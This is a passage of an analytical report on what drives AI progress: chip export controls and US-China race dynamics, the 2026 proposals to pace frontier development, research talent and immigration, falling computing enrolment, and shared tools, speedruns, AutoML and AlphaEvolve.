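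Chinese companies got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule targeting this practice took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres now need licences for advanced chips if they supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies that want looser rules have a reason to make such forecasts, but the article still suggests that efficient methods can't fully replace chips.

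### Whether China is running the same race

The payoff table assumes that both governments have the same goal. Kyle Chan, whose testimony describes the Chinese programmes, doubts this. Many American developers aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. On the Brookings podcast, Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but mainly want to spread it through the economy. They care more about low cost, wide adoption and robots than about having the best model. He expects China to progress faster than the United States on robots and other physical uses of AI.

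If Chan is right, China can get much of what it wants by following closely and cheaply, and it has less reason to fear being second. The race to AGI would then be mostly between American companies, and commercial competition would explain more of it. But China's goals may partly reflect its lack of chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes them to industry constraints as well as government policy. Executives at DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI, and Chinese companies might put more effort into the frontier if they had as many chips as their American rivals.

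Another objection is that talk of a race helps to create one. In the CFR podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls the idea that China would race ahead if the United States slowed down "complete BS". Edelman asks whether American restrictions and rhetoric strengthened the nationalists in the Chinese government and made its very expensive chip programme politically possible, but admits that the answer may never be known.

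American pressure seems to have increased China's ambitions but not created them. In 2014 China announced plans to become a leading chipmaker, and in 2017 it announced plans to become a leader in AI, both before the main US controls. But according to Chan, two rounds of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, "kicked China's semiconductor efforts into high gear". By trying to protect its own position, each government has given the other a reason to spend more.

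### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. They didn't call for a pause, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow AI development alone.

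Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of AI progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026) turned this plan into an outline for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline includes risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop the next one. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this wait to itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

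In the November essay, Amodei cites rivalry with China as one reason to oppose a general pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China, since a larger lead would give American companies more time to be careful. In the September essay, Amodei says that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but the lead is only six to nine months. The United States could not delay that long and stay ahead unless China slowed down as well.

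The plan is weak here because the Chinese government has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place, especially while the United States restricts its access to chips. An agreement would probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to some American technology or a share in the benefits of more advanced models. Amodei also has a commercial interest in export controls, because they hold back companies that compete with Anthropic.

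David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, opposes new rules for a different reason. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they were worried, and argued that product liability should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

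The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable, since established companies can usually afford compliance more easily than new ones. But telling each company to slow down on its own doesn't solve the problem in the July letter, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. None of these objections depends on China, which fits Edelman's view that the race is often used to justify policies that people want for other reasons.

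Others have used rivalry as a reason to negotiate. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, makes Chinese restraint a condition of any American slowdown, as in an assurance game. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the idea at their September talks. Trump rejected such cooperation soon afterwards (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Even so, the two countries have agreed on a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for reporting incidents.

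Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei said in December he would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Such a freeze would need a reliable way to detect large training runs in the United States and China. An emergency channel can't provide that, because it depends on each government choosing to report what its own companies have done.

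## The case that education and talent drive progress

Companies and governments can buy chips, but they still need people to devise new methods and make them work. People who see talent as the main driver argue that the pace of progress depends on how many researchers can do this and how good they are. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang take this view in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), calling the contest between American and Chinese models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". Some supporters care most about the total number of trained people. Others think a few exceptional researchers matter far more than the rest, a view found in NCUSCR's *The Most Important People in the U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the page for a talk by Ma.

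### Ways into the field

The traditional way into AI research is a doctorate, which usually takes at least five years. Students learn to choose a problem, design experiments and tell a real improvement from a lucky result. The 63 North American departments tracked in the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, a record and 51% more than in 2020. Only some of these graduates work on AI. Inside Higher Ed put AI and machine learning at 28% of computing doctorates in 2022–23. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, up from 154 in 2010.

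Online courses reach far more people than doctoral programs. In 2011 Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, taught a free machine learning course that enrolled over 100,000 students, according to the *Courses* page of his website. About 13,000 of them finished it. American and Canadian universities produced 134 new AI PhDs that year. Those who finished the course knew much less than someone with a doctorate, but they didn't need a place at Stanford or several free years. Chen (2012), in *Experiment in learning*, describes fitting the course around a job and preferring it to a classroom course or a theoretical textbook. The course had reached 4.8 million learners by the time Coursera retired it, according to Class Central.

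Later courses brought new research to students sooner. Stanford's CS231n, first taught in 2015, covered the neural networks that had transformed image recognition only three years earlier. Enrolment on campus grew from 150 to 750 in two years, and anyone could use the notes and assignments. Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas founded fast.ai in 2016 for students with about a year of programming experience, who train a working model in the first lesson and learn the theory afterwards. In a public contest in 2018, Howard worked with a former fast.ai student and another engineer to train an image-recognition model to a standard accuracy in 18 minutes, using about $40 of rented computing. Their time beat Google's best in the contest.

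AI residencies shorten the research apprenticeship. Google started a one-year programme in 2016, and OpenAI later offered a six-month one. Both were partly for people with strong backgrounds in other fields. But every resident needs an experienced supervisor, so the programmes are small. Google's first group had fewer than 30 people.

Others learn by improving public code. Keller Jordan and several collaborators developed Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, and used it in an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with a version of Muon in 2025.

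These cases show that people outside the largest companies can contribute to software progress, but they are probably exceptions. A course can teach how a neural network learns, but very few people get to practise on tens of thousands of chips, and nearly all of them work for a handful of companies. Online teaching has therefore increased the number of people who can use and adapt known methods more than the number who can lead frontier research.

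### Where researchers train and where they work

The Carnegie study traces the careers of over 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and compares them with a smaller sample from 2022.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |

China trained more of these researchers and kept a larger share of them. Of those with a Chinese first degree, 69% worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. If that share had stayed at 57%, China's gain would have been about half as large. China gained very little from immigration, since researchers with Chinese first degrees account for about 39 of its 41 percentage points. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) reports that special visas and research grants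 have attracted few foreigners.

The United States depends much more on people who trained elsewhere. Only 13% of the authors took their first degree there. Although 89% of that group stayed, about two-thirds of the authors working in the country came from abroad. Most who come seem to settle. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the United States and only ten had gone to China. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, so even a few departures can matter a great deal.

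Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Net arrivals averaged about 325 people a month at the peak in 2022 and 26 a month in 2025. The data leave out talent in China, the largest source of researchers, so they may miss many moves from there.

Even a fall this large changes the workforce slowly. The United States had 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the same data, so net arrivals at the 2022 peak added less than 2% a year. The damage would come from many years of low immigration or from losing a few people of Yang's ability.

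Visa policy is one likely cause of the fall, and it has become less predictable since 2025. A 2020 American order already barred some Chinese graduate students with suspected links to military research. In May 2025 the US government said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in "critical fields", but in August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for H-1B visas, which skilled foreign workers use. Later guidance exempted people who switch from a student visa while in the country, including many graduates of American universities. By contrast, China introduced a K visa in October 2025 that lets young science and technology graduates enter without a job offer.

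New international graduate enrolment fell 19% in the United States in 2025 but rose 3% at Asian universities, according to The Business Standard's *Hard times for PhD degrees in US*. Foreign students made up 64% of those starting computer science doctorates in North America that year, so visa rules affect most of the people training to be researchers in the field there.

### What companies pay for a few people

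Pay offers in 2025 suggest that AI companies consider some researchers very hard to replace. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported in July that Meta had hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme, for about $250 million over four years.

Such a salary is less strange when compared with the cost of chips. Deitke's pay is about $62 million a year, while Anthropic spent on research computing at an annual rate of $19.4 billion in the first half of 2026. A researcher who made a budget of that size 0.3% more productive would cover that salary, perhaps by stopping one large experiment that was going to fail. This also explains why pay rose along with spending on chips, since a good decision is worth more when it affects more computing power.

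The offers are weaker evidence that training more people in general would drive progress. Companies were bidding for a small group who had already worked on advanced models, and may have been paying partly for knowledge of a rival's methods. Meanwhile, many recent graduates were struggling to find a first programming job.

### A larger pool and a larger team

Adding researchers helps in different ways depending on whether they work independently or together. Suppose each researcher has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of making a discovery as important as the Transformer. If 1,000 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

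$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

With 10,000 people it rises to 63%. A larger pool should also contain more people of exceptional ability. If ability is distributed the same way in both groups, the group with ten times as many people should have about ten times as many above any fixed standard.

The calculation assumes that people try different things, but many of them chase the same result. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, had to work out how to build a reasoning model because OpenAI had kept its method secret. They released an open-weight reasoning model, but much of their effort went into rediscovering what OpenAI already knew.

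Researchers on a larger team can also duplicate each other's work. Suppose two researchers face ten equally promising ideas and each picks five at random. On average they choose 2.5 of the same ones, so together they test 7.5 ideas instead of ten. They can avoid the overlap by talking, but that takes time, and the number of possible one-on-one conversations grows quickly, from ten among five people to 1,225 among fifty. Team members also share the same chips. For reasons like these, economists often include a penalty in their models for adding researchers in parallel.

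Many of the best-known advances in AI came from small teams. Three researchers in Toronto built AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning, and trained it on two graphics cards. Four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing created ResNet in 2015. Each of its layers adds a correction to its input, which makes it possible to train very deep networks. The Chinese news site Phoenix, summarising an essay by Ma, reports that Nature found the ResNet paper to be the most cited of this century. The Transformer paper had eight authors and the first GPT paper had four.

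Famous successes are a biased sample because people forget the thousands of small teams that found nothing. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) tested the pattern on more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams more often produced work that later researchers cited without citing its predecessors, while large teams more often built on existing ideas. Citations are an imperfect measure of originality, but the result fits the history of AI fairly well.

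Small teams also rely on the work of many other people. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of images labelled by tens of thousands of online workers. Six of the eight Transformer authors were born outside the United States, so a country that trained and hired only its own citizens would have been much less likely to bring them together. Large teams then turn such ideas into frontier models; Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 authors. The evidence favours drawing on a large and varied pool of people to find new ideas, and using large teams to make them work at scale.

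Comparing China with the United States gives a rough test of how much the number of researchers matters. Phoenix cites estimates by the research company Digital Science that China has 51,000 active AI researchers and the United States has 14,000. In the research production function, a seventh of the computing power would hold China to 38% of the American pace if the two countries had equal staff, but 3.6 times the staff would raise that to 72%. A large workforce could therefore make up for much of a chip shortage but not all of it, which is consistent with China being close behind. The 72% estimate is probably too high, since few of the 51,000 have access to enough chips for frontier research.

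Growth rates are harder to reconcile with the view that the number of researchers is the main driver of progress. The yearly number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada doubled from 2020 to 2024, while training compute, at its usual rate, grew about 600-fold. A supporter could answer that the slowest-growing input limits progress, and the 2025 pay offers support this for the most experienced researchers. But frontier companies have also hired physicists, mathematicians and software engineers, so the number of AI doctorates doesn't set a firm limit on how fast these companies can grow.

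### The fall in computing enrolment

Fewer American students are studying computing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year institutions and 10.4% among graduate students. Total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%. Enrolment in health subjects grew 6.2% at four-year institutions, so some students may be choosing careers that seem safer from automation.

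The United States may run short of researchers. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found that 15% fewer students started computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024, and projects fewer PhDs in the early 2030s as a result. Today's record number of graduates is weak evidence about future supply, because those graduates started their degrees years ago.

Visas and money are more likely causes of the drop in new doctoral students than lack of interest. In the departments that the association tracks, international applications rose 88% from 2022 to 2025 and domestic ones rose 44%. Graduate study also shrank outside computing, and Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports that the number of new full-time students across science, engineering and health fell about 10% in 2025. Universities may find it harder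 to teach more students later, since 90% of the computing departments in the survey lost at least one faculty member in 2025.

A shortage would still develop slowly. If new entrants normally make up a tenth of the research workforce each year and their number falls permanently by 15%, the workforce would be about 7% smaller after five years than it would otherwise have been. If software progress scales with the square root of labour, it would be about 4% slower. Losing the very best students would do more harm than losing average ones, but companies and foreign universities would also try hardest to recruit them.

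The other interpretation is that AI is replacing the entry-level work that made a computing degree attractive. This fits the undergraduate figures better, because the fall is specific to computing. Stanford HAI links falling enrolment to a weaker market for first programming jobs, and notes that employment among the youngest software developers has declined since 2024 even as AI hiring has grown. But students act on expectations that could be wrong. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, so AI doesn't explain all the missing jobs. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) names the cost of study and new limits on federal graduate loans as further pressures on enrolment.

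Some students may have moved to AI degrees instead of leaving the field. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* reports that 16 of 135 departments have a bachelor's degree in AI and another 25 are planning one. Such moves probably explain little of the 2026 decline, because the federal classification counts AI degrees as part of computer and information sciences. Stanford HAI also points to a 17% rise in master's graduates in AI-related software subjects from 2023 to 2024, but most of them chose their courses before the job market weakened.

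The fall in new doctoral students is the more worrying decline for AI progress, because very few people with a bachelor's degree in computing go on to frontier research. The loss of entry-level jobs could matter later, because many engineers learn to run large systems through junior work. If companies stop hiring beginners, they will have fewer experienced engineers in ten years, unless AI systems can do the experienced engineers' work too by then.

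## The case that shared tools and AutoML multiply research effort

The supply of researchers matters less if each of them can do more, and AI researchers have unusually good tools. Someone with a new idea can download the data, the code and often a trained model, change one thing, and find out within hours whether the score improved. AutoML automates part of the search for improvements. In the research production function, such tools work like extra labour or experiment compute. People who see these tools as the main driver of progress think they explain why a fairly small field has moved so fast.

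### Shared data, shared code and a score

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) argues that AI research moves quickly because researchers publish their data, publish code that lets others rerun the whole experiment, and compete in public challenges where everyone works on the same task and a fixed rule scores the results. All three practices are decades old, but cloud computing and code-sharing websites made them almost effortless in the 2010s. Donoho calls the combination "frictionless reproducibility".

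Progress slows if shared data, shared code or a common challenge is missing. In the Netflix Prize, a film-rating prediction contest that ended in 2009, teams had the same data and scoring rule but mostly kept their code to themselves, so they couldn't build directly on each other's work. Clinical researchers often publish their methods but can't publish patients' records. Researchers who share data and code without a challenge have no agreed way to tell whether a new analysis is better than the last.

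When a field has all three, a researcher can rerun a new result within minutes of hearing about it, try a change and post a better score for others to beat. Donoho thinks this attracts many more contributors and lets them trust results they didn't produce. In psychology, by contrast, *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication study in which 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows reproduced. If each result had a 31% chance of reproducing, three results that build on each other would have only a 3% chance of all reproducing.

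Donoho also makes the stronger claim that the particular inventions hardly matter. He argues that if neural networks hadn't taken off in 2012, the same process would have improved some other method about as much. This is hard to test because AI researchers adopted these habits in the same years that they got much faster chips and far more money. His own example of protein structure prediction is some evidence against this claim. Researchers in that field have run open contests since 1994, and their predictions improved gradually, but the biggest jump came when DeepMind entered with a new design and, as Donoho complains, overwhelming computing power.

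### ImageNet and AlexNet

The best-known success of this way of working is ImageNet, the labelled image collection that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues released in 2009. From 2010 they ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses about every test image, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. The winning error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet cut it to 15.3%, while the second-best team had 26.2%.

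AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across an image. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, but most computer vision researchers had preferred other methods. Without a common test, they might have argued about the design for years, but AlexNet's lead of 11 percentage points on a test they all accepted was hard to dismiss. Alex Krizhevsky, one of AlexNet's three creators, also published code for training such networks on graphics cards. Most teams in the 2013 contest used convolutional networks, and by 2015 ResNet had reduced the error rate to 3.6%.

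A contest can also mislead, because thousands of people tuning their programs to one test may learn its quirks. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images in the same way as the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, so the original scores were too high. But the progress was real, since the ranking of the models hardly changed and models that had gained more on the old test also gained more on the new one.

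ImageNet supports Donoho's claim that good methods spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that sharing produced the method. Convolutional networks were over twenty years old, and they started winning when researchers had both a very large dataset and chips fast enough to use it.

### Libraries that everyone builds on

Much of what researchers share is ordinary software. Most of them now build and train neural networks with PyTorch, a library that Facebook's AI laboratory released in 2017. Its most valuable feature is automatic differentiation, which calculates how much a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the network's error. Training depends on these calculations. Researchers once derived the formulas for them by hand, and had to derive them again whenever they changed the network.

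PyTorch does this by recording each operation as the program runs and then working backwards. Take a network with one parameter, w = 3, which multiplies an input of 2 to predict a target of 5. The prediction is 6, the difference from the target is 1, and the squared error is 1. Going backwards, the squared error changes at 2 times the difference, which is 2. The difference changes one for one with the prediction, and the prediction changes at the rate of the input, 2. Multiplying these gives

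$$2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$$

so increasing w makes the error worse. A training step of 0.1 × 4 lowers w to 2.6, the new prediction is 5.2, and the squared error drops from 1 to 0.04. The same backward pass works for any network, and it takes only a few times as long as making the prediction, even with billions of parameters. Testing the parameters one at a time would take billions of predictions.

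The company Hugging Face runs a public library of trained models. Before it existed, using another group's model could mean days of work on unfamiliar code. Now a few lines of code download and run a model, and the same lines work for thousands of others. The library passed a million models in 2024.

These tools save a great deal of labour, but a tool that everyone already has can't keep accelerating progress. If PyTorch doubled what each researcher could do, software progress would speed up once and then stay at the new pace. Tools could be the main driver of continuing acceleration only if they kept improving at a similar rate.

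### The contest to retrain GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in which Keller Jordan and collaborators tested Muon, shows how much small shared improvements can speed up training. Entrants train a small language model to match the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, which means it gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27, on a geometric average. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published the starting code in 2024, which took 45 minutes to reach that loss. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, entrants had cut the time to about three minutes by January 2025.

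*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported the current record of 6.7 seconds on 28 October. It also lists every record since January 2025. More than 70 changes cut the time from 214 seconds to 68, with an average gain of about 1.6% each. One was simply an upgrade to a newer version of PyTorch, which saved 2.4%. Two much larger changes then cut the time to 39.9 seconds and then 6.7, a tenfold speed-up compared with the threefold speed-up from all the earlier changes.

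Brunborg's idea was to use the ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the H100s worked. These processors use 37 billion tokens of training text to build a table of which tokens usually follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Most of the gain comes from ordinary text and common short phrases, such as birthday wishes. The hints also help with passages that appear only a few times, such as a line from *The Merchant of Venice*. On several of these rare passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for the record-holding model.

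It is unclear how useful this would be for a frontier model, which trains on far more text and can memorise more of it. Some methods from the contest do work at scale, including Muon. Moonshot AI used it for Kimi K2, and METR (2026) noted in April that the developers of GLM-4.5 used it too. The cost of matching the largest GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, according to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026). Karpathy says many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun. Cheaper computing also helped a lot. If its price fell 1.5-fold a year, that would explain about 17-fold of the roughly 600-fold drop.

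The contest works partly because entering is cheaper than testing almost any question about frontier models. At $2 per chip-hour, a 40-second run on eight chips costs about 18 cents, so $100 is enough for more than 500 runs.

### What a pretrained model saves

Of everything a researcher can download, a pretrained model costs the most to make. By DeepSeek's figures, pretraining took about 2.7 million of the 2.8 million chip-hours in V3's official training, while the final stage that turned the model into a useful assistant took only about 5,000. A company that downloaded the pretrained version and used as many chip-hours as DeepSeek did for the final stage would pay roughly $10,000 for chip time instead of $5.6 million. The saving is proportionally smaller today because developers use much more reinforcement learning after pretraining.

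*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) showed how adapting a model can take even fewer resources. A network stores its parameters in large tables of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries, and ordinary training adjusts all of them. LoRA leaves the table unchanged and learns a correction to it, made by multiplying two narrow tables. If each is 8 numbers wide, together they have 65,536 entries, 0.4% as many as the original. Training therefore needs much less memory, and one downloaded model can serve dozens of purposes with a small correction for each.

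American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform nearly as well as frontier models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). It reports that no American open-weight model matches this combination. The findings come from a seven-month investigation, published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The evidence comes mainly from three companies, so it is better evidence of why firms use these models than of how many do.

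IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not include any of this use.

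Anysphere, the third company, is the most relevant to AI progress. It makes the programming tool Cursor and built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI. Anysphere could therefore use its chips and staff to make the model better at programming, without first paying to train it on general language. The public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the base model.

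The chairs worry that this convenience will turn into dependence. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, though it could replace most others almost immediately. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The report also warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model for a few thousand dollars, because attackers can alter the model using the same access that researchers use to improve it.

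Relying on a few shared models can also mislead researchers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with random rewards to train a Qwen mathematics model. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Many researchers were testing new training methods on Qwen at the time, so some of the gains they reported may have come from a peculiarity of that model.

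### Automating the choice of settings

Before training starts, a developer has to choose many settings, called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers and the learning rate (0.1 in the one-parameter example above). A bad choice can ruin a training run, and people used to find good ones by experience and patience. The simplest form of AutoML tries different values systematically.

Trying every combination on a grid is wasteful. Suppose only the learning rate matters out of two settings. A grid of three values for each takes nine runs but tests only three learning rates, while nine random choices test nine. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) made this argument in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. Random search is also surprisingly reliable. The chance that at least one of 60 random choices is among the best 5% is

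$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

however many settings there are. Among the best 5% may still be well short of the best, though.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to choose the next trial. A statistical model predicts the score of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. The program picks the setting with the highest expected improvement over the current best. If the best accuracy so far is 80%, a setting that will certainly reach 81% has an expected improvement of 1 point. Another setting might reach 74% or 84% with equal probability. Its average is 79%, but its expected improvement is half of 4, or 2 points, because a failed trial leaves the current best at 80%. The program therefore tries the riskier setting first. DeepMind's engineers tuned AlphaGo this way before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and the tuned version won 66.5% of its games against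 the untuned one.

The largest savings usually come from stopping weak candidates early. Suppose a developer wants to compare 81 settings, and a full training run takes 81 units of computing. The program briefly trains a model with each setting, keeps the best third, triples the training for those and repeats.

| Stage | Settings | Training for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
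| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The whole search takes 405 units, while training all 81 settings fully would take 6,561. If the program continues each run from where it stopped, the total is 297.

The first cut could eliminate the setting that would have done best in the end. A low learning rate, for example, often looks poor at first and does well later. Hyperband, a method that Li, Jamieson and colleagues published in 2018, reduces this risk by running several such contests side by side. Some start with many settings and cut early, while others start with a few and train each one for longer.

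A 16-fold saving on every experiment would quadruple the pace of software progress, assuming the usual exponents of one half. But choosing settings is only one kind of experiment, and nobody can afford even a handful of full-size trials of a frontier model. Developers therefore tune small models and try to carry the settings over to large ones. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found a way to scale a network so that the best learning rate stays almost the same as the network grows. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, used its settings for one with 6.7 billion and beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took only 7% as much compute as the large model's pretraining.

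### Searching for the design itself

Neural architecture search lets a program choose a neural network's structure as well as its settings. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google made the idea famous in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They used one network, the controller, to design others. It described each network piece by piece, choosing the size and number of pattern detectors in each layer and which earlier layers to connect to it. Their system then built the network, trained it on small images and measured its accuracy on images held back from training.

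The controller's reward was the network's accuracy cubed, which widens the gap between good networks and very good ones. A network with 92% accuracy earned about 0.78. If recent networks had averaged 0.73, the extra 0.05 made the controller slightly more likely to repeat the choices that produced the new network. When a network scored below the average, the controller became less likely to repeat the choices that produced it. Over thousands of attempts, the controller learned which combinations worked.

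Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks on 800 chips over about four weeks, the equivalent of 61 years on one chip. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, only 0.09 percentage points better than a comparable human design. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) greatly reduced the computation needed by letting all the candidate networks share one set of parameters, so that the program didn't have to train each from scratch. Their search took less than 16 hours on a single chip.

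Li and Talwalkar's *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested how much the method of choosing candidates contributed by replacing it with random choice and keeping everything else as similar as possible. Random search with early stopping did at least as well as the shared-parameter method of Pham and colleagues on both tests, one with images and one with text. When the random candidates also shared parameters, the best result on text matched or beat the leading search methods. Li and Talwalkar also found that missing code and details made many published results hard to reproduce, even though the field should have been ideal for Donoho's kind of sharing.

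The likely explanation is that people had already done most of the work by deciding which networks the program could choose from. If nearly all of them are good, choosing at random is a reasonable strategy. This limits how much credit the programs deserve for the results.

Some of their discoveries have lasted, however. A network passes numbers between layers through a simple function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) searched for a better one and found a smooth alternative, which they named Swish:

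$$\text{Swish}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Other researchers had already proposed the same function, but the search made it popular, and Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and many other language models use it. The function brought a modest gain. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models mattered much more, and people devised all three.

### From AutoML-Zero to AlphaEvolve

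In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues at Google removed the small menu. They gave their program little beyond basic mathematical operations and started it with empty learning algorithms. The program repeatedly took a few algorithms from a population, copied the best, changed the copy at random and discarded the oldest. It rediscovered small neural networks and a way of training them with gradients, along with several tricks that human researchers use. But the tasks were tiny, and an accurate algorithm could be as rare as one in a trillion candidates. Random changes would not find something as complicated as a modern language model in a search that large.

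AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, replaces the random changes with informed ones. Google's Gemini models read a program and suggest edits, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further edits. This resembles Donoho's public challenge, with language models as the competitors. It also shares the main limitation of needing a score that a computer can calculate.

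AlphaEvolve found a faster way to split up a matrix multiplication that Google uses in training Gemini. That step ran 23% faster, but this cut Gemini's total training time by only 1% because the step was a small part of the work. A 23% speed-up saves about 19% of the step's time, so the step must have taken up about 5% of the training time, which is the most that any speed-up of it could have saved.

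A 1% saving is valuable on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is small compared with the usual pace of progress. If software efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given result falls by 1% about every three days. AlphaEvolve would need to find more than a hundred such savings a year to account for all of that progress. Its other successes include a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google said that AlphaEvolve also cut the time engineers spend on this kind of optimisation from weeks to days, which may matter more than any single saving.

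In 2026 developers tried AI systems on the GPT-2 contest, which allows direct comparison with human competitors. The first gains were small. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in February, mostly by using the chips' memory better. Two earlier AI systems had improved the record by 0.9% and 1.3%.

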